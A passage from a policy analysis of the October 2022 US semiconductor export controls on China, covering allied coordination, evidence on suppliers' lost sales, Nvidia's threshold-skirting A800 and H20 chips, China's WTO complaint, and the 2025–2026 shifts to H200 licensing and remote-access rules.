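Kevin Wolf, now a partner at Akin, was Borman's boss as assistant secretary for export administration under Obama. He discussed the rule in late 2022 on *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf*, a podcast from the technology policy think tank ITIF. He expected the rule to be "very effective" in the short term because American companies dominated several technologies that China needed. But he warned that if allies such as the Netherlands and Japan don't adopt the same controls, the controls stop working over time and then become counterproductive, because the money goes to America's competitors.

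Many commenters made the same point to BIS. Some wanted BIS to get agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement before imposing new controls. Others said foreign companies had begun to "design out" American parts to escape US jurisdiction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the law allowed it to act first when security required, and that it was still seeking agreement. As concessions, it adopted a licensing policy that considered whether a buyer could easily replace the American item, and it gave toolmakers in the United States and allied countries more time to find parts suppliers outside China. Some comments led BIS to tighten the controls. For example, it added a second way of depositing cobalt to the equipment list after a commenter pointed out the omission.

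The early evidence fits Wolf's forecast. China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell 40 percent in November 2022, before any ally had acted, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. One month of trade data is weak evidence, though. In December, news reports said the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to adopt their own controls. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, so Estevez got most of the agreement he had counted on, but nine to eleven months late.

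Dutch and Japanese export controls still don't match the American ones. In November 2026 the Senate was considering a bill to compel both countries to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Do lost sales weaken American companies?

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, made this objection in a July 2023 article titled "Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive". The reasoning is that sales in China pay for research at home, so a company that loses those sales will eventually lose its technical lead. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) modeled the effect of American chipmakers losing access to the Chinese commercial market, but the October 2022 rule cut off far less than that.

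The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that trade with China was important but said concerns about trade "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. One commenter quoted the law's requirement that the government fully consider the economic impact of export controls. BIS replied that it would ask for public input on its annual report to Congress, but it did not estimate lost sales.

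The best data on the question are in *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. The economists collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organizations to the Entity List and two similar lists, then used a commercial database of supply relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to those organizations.

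The study measured investors' reaction by comparing each supplier's share price with what a standard model predicted, from 10 days before the listing to 20 days after. The sample had 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. Share prices fell 2.5 percent more than expected, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and the group about $130 billion.

The economists also followed suppliers for three years before and after a listing, comparing them with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell. Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and these terminations rose by 50 to 75 percent. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

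In the yearly comparisons, the economists left out 17 of the 156 cases because the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Leaving them out makes it easier to find harm, although the economists report similar, noisier results with those cases included.

But Crosignani and colleagues studied what happens when BIS lists a particular buyer, not the October 2022 rule, which restricts particular products for a whole country. Their share price data also stop within three months of the rule. The rule's effect on a supplier could be larger than a listing's, because a company that cannot sell an A100 to one Chinese customer cannot sell it to another, or smaller, because the rule covers few products. The study also does not confirm the last step of Atkinson's argument, because suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly. The economists take this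 as a sign that the suppliers' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much.

One of the economists, Marco Macchiavelli, took the argument further in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate with Girishankar and Borman that CSIS published. He wrote that export controls harm the companies that make the technologies the government wants to protect. Girishankar and Borman conceded that controls reduce sales, but argued that the real danger is a foreign rival making the sale instead, because then the American company loses the business and China still gets the technology. That is a good argument for controls that allies share, but a weaker defense of the October 2022 rule, which BIS issued before the allies had agreed.

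Borman had been milder when he spoke for himself in June. According to Export Compliance Daily, he saw "validity to both perspectives" in the arguments that controls drain research budgets and that they push China to develop its own technology. He said the hard part was calibrating the controls and anticipating their consequences, including retaliation. He also asked whether there would be enough of a market outside China if BIS broadened the chip controls.

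### The text was hard to follow

Companies reacted to the U.S. persons control before BIS explained it. Many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other work.

In late October, BIS published its first answers to frequently asked questions, covering some of the U.S. persons requirements and the meaning of a chipmaking "facility". Kendler had promised to publish more on a rolling basis, but none had appeared by late January 2023, days before the comment period closed. She acknowledged in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Issue More China Chip Controls FAQs 'as Soon as Possible'* that the answers were coming out "a little bit more slowly" than she had hoped. She said the next set would "absolutely" include more about U.S. persons.

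One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would break it unknowingly or give up legitimate sales to be safe. Another said that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand, and pointed to its public briefing and staff training. But it agreed that the rule was ambiguous about how to calculate a chip's operations per second. The rule did not define an "operation", and the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS rewrote the formula with help from its technical advisory committee.

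BIS also narrowed the U.S. persons control. A commenter had noted that no ally had told its citizens that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could in itself count as supporting weapons of mass destruction. BIS's reply did not defend that reasoning. The agency exempted individual Americans who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries, so an American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker could again service machines in China without his own license.

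Several commenters blamed the confusion on BIS's haste. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers, an argument it had left out of the original preamble.

### Nvidia's A800 and the revised chip limits

Nvidia showed how easily a company could design around the chip thresholds. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, it announced the A800 for Chinese customers. The A800 had the same computing power as the A100, but Nvidia had slowed its NVLink connections from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its total transfer rate, including its PCIe connection, was 464 gigabytes per second. This fell below one of the two thresholds that a chip had to meet to require a license, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without one.

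In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed from the test. (It told one commenter that it was keeping it, but the revised entry contains no such limit.) Under the new entry, a data center chip needed a license if it met either of two conditions:

- its "total processing performance" (TPP), a more precise version of the old product, was 4,800 or more;
- its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92.

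The A800 met the first condition. The second condition stops a manufacturer from replacing one controlled chip with several small ones that together do the same work. BIS also created a lower tier for somewhat weaker chips and extended the license requirement to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025. A company can design a chip to fall just below any published limit.

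### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

By early 2023, a commenter had told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule had given "a significant boost" to Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. Another argued that Chinese weapons mostly used older chips made in China, and that China could probably learn to make advanced ones, slowly and at great cost. BIS admitted that some weapons might not need the best chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did need them. It had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China could not yet make, and it asked the public for information about what Chinese companies could do.

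Macchiavelli saw signs of a backlash in Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained an advanced chip, and in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which got competitive results with much less computing. He acknowledged that there was little evidence on the size of the effect, though his own research found that Chinese organizations that BIS listed replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their existing suppliers in other countries earned more.

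Girishankar and Borman called this objection "valid" but answered that China's drive for self-sufficiency predated the controls, citing the state industrial plan Made in China 2025. They argued that the controls should be judged by whether China would have advanced faster without them, and they thought it would have. Chinese chips and tools still lagged despite huge subsidies, and Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips.

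Girishankar and Borman asked the right question, but their evidence only partly answers it. The price of smuggled chips does show that the controls impose a cost. The lag in Chinese chipmaking is weaker evidence, because catching up would be hard even without controls. The two added that gaining time is useful only if the United States uses it to invest.

In his June interview, Borman said the controls had so far met their goal of keeping Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips. China had obtained some chips it shouldn't have, he said, but "those weren't produced by Chinese fabs". Whether he was right depends on what counts as "most advanced". SMIC made the main chip in Huawei's 2023 phone on a 7-nanometer process, well past the 16/14-nanometer threshold in the October 2022 rule. His claim was sound if the goal was to keep Chinese factories behind the world's best, but if it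 was to stop production beyond that threshold, the controls had failed almost two years before he spoke.

Events in 2026 support the second reading, though only indirectly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in a chip industry newsletter, reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had ended up in China. Buyers would have less reason to seek out restricted chips if Chinese factories could make equally good ones in sufficient numbers. But the demand could come from a shortage of Chinese chips as much as from their lower quality, so it doesn't show how far the factories have advanced. The article also makes smuggling look more serious than Borman suggested in his answer.

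### China's trade complaint and the use of controls in bargaining

In December 2022 China brought a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It alleged that the controls broke US obligations under four agreements, which cover trade in goods, trade in services, investment measures and intellectual property. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of having "continuously overstretched the notion of national security".

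WTO rules allow countries to restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, so the case depends on whether controls this broad qualify. China also had little prospect of enforcing a win, because the United States could block an adverse ruling by appealing it to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019.

BIS didn't directly answer the complaint in its 2023 replies, but it did respond to a similar comment that the rule contradicted American support for free trade and that China might retaliate. BIS said it had imposed the controls to protect national security and that they were not "protective trade measures".

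That defense became harder to maintain in 2025, when the second Trump administration began to bargain with export controls, relaxing restrictions on chips as China eased its own limits on rare earth exports. In their August essay, Girishankar and Borman called this reversal "worrying", along with reports that companies were getting licenses in exchange for a share of their revenue. They wrote that controls are "a tool, not a strategy" and that bargaining with them makes them look negotiable. In June Borman had also warned that controls agreed in trade talks could end up weaker.

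In the fall of 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned affiliates, then suspended the change within two months because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra reported.

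### The law as of December 2026

BIS put the H200 decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a license to send these chips to China, but BIS now decides case by case instead of presuming denial. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times that of the A100, which BIS set out to keep out of China in 2022.

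The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and it may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships within the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other places. BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips and for shipments to China from third countries.

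Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, said the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security press release). BIS had resisted a similar argument about lost sales in 2023.

The government tightened the rules again in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, with comments open until January 19, 2027. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU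 Remote Access* (2026), linked data centers count together toward the limit, and centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies there with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. In his June 2025 interview, Borman had said that BIS most needed to learn what was leaving third countries and where it was going.

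The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Commerce Department had drafted the 2022 chip rule itself.
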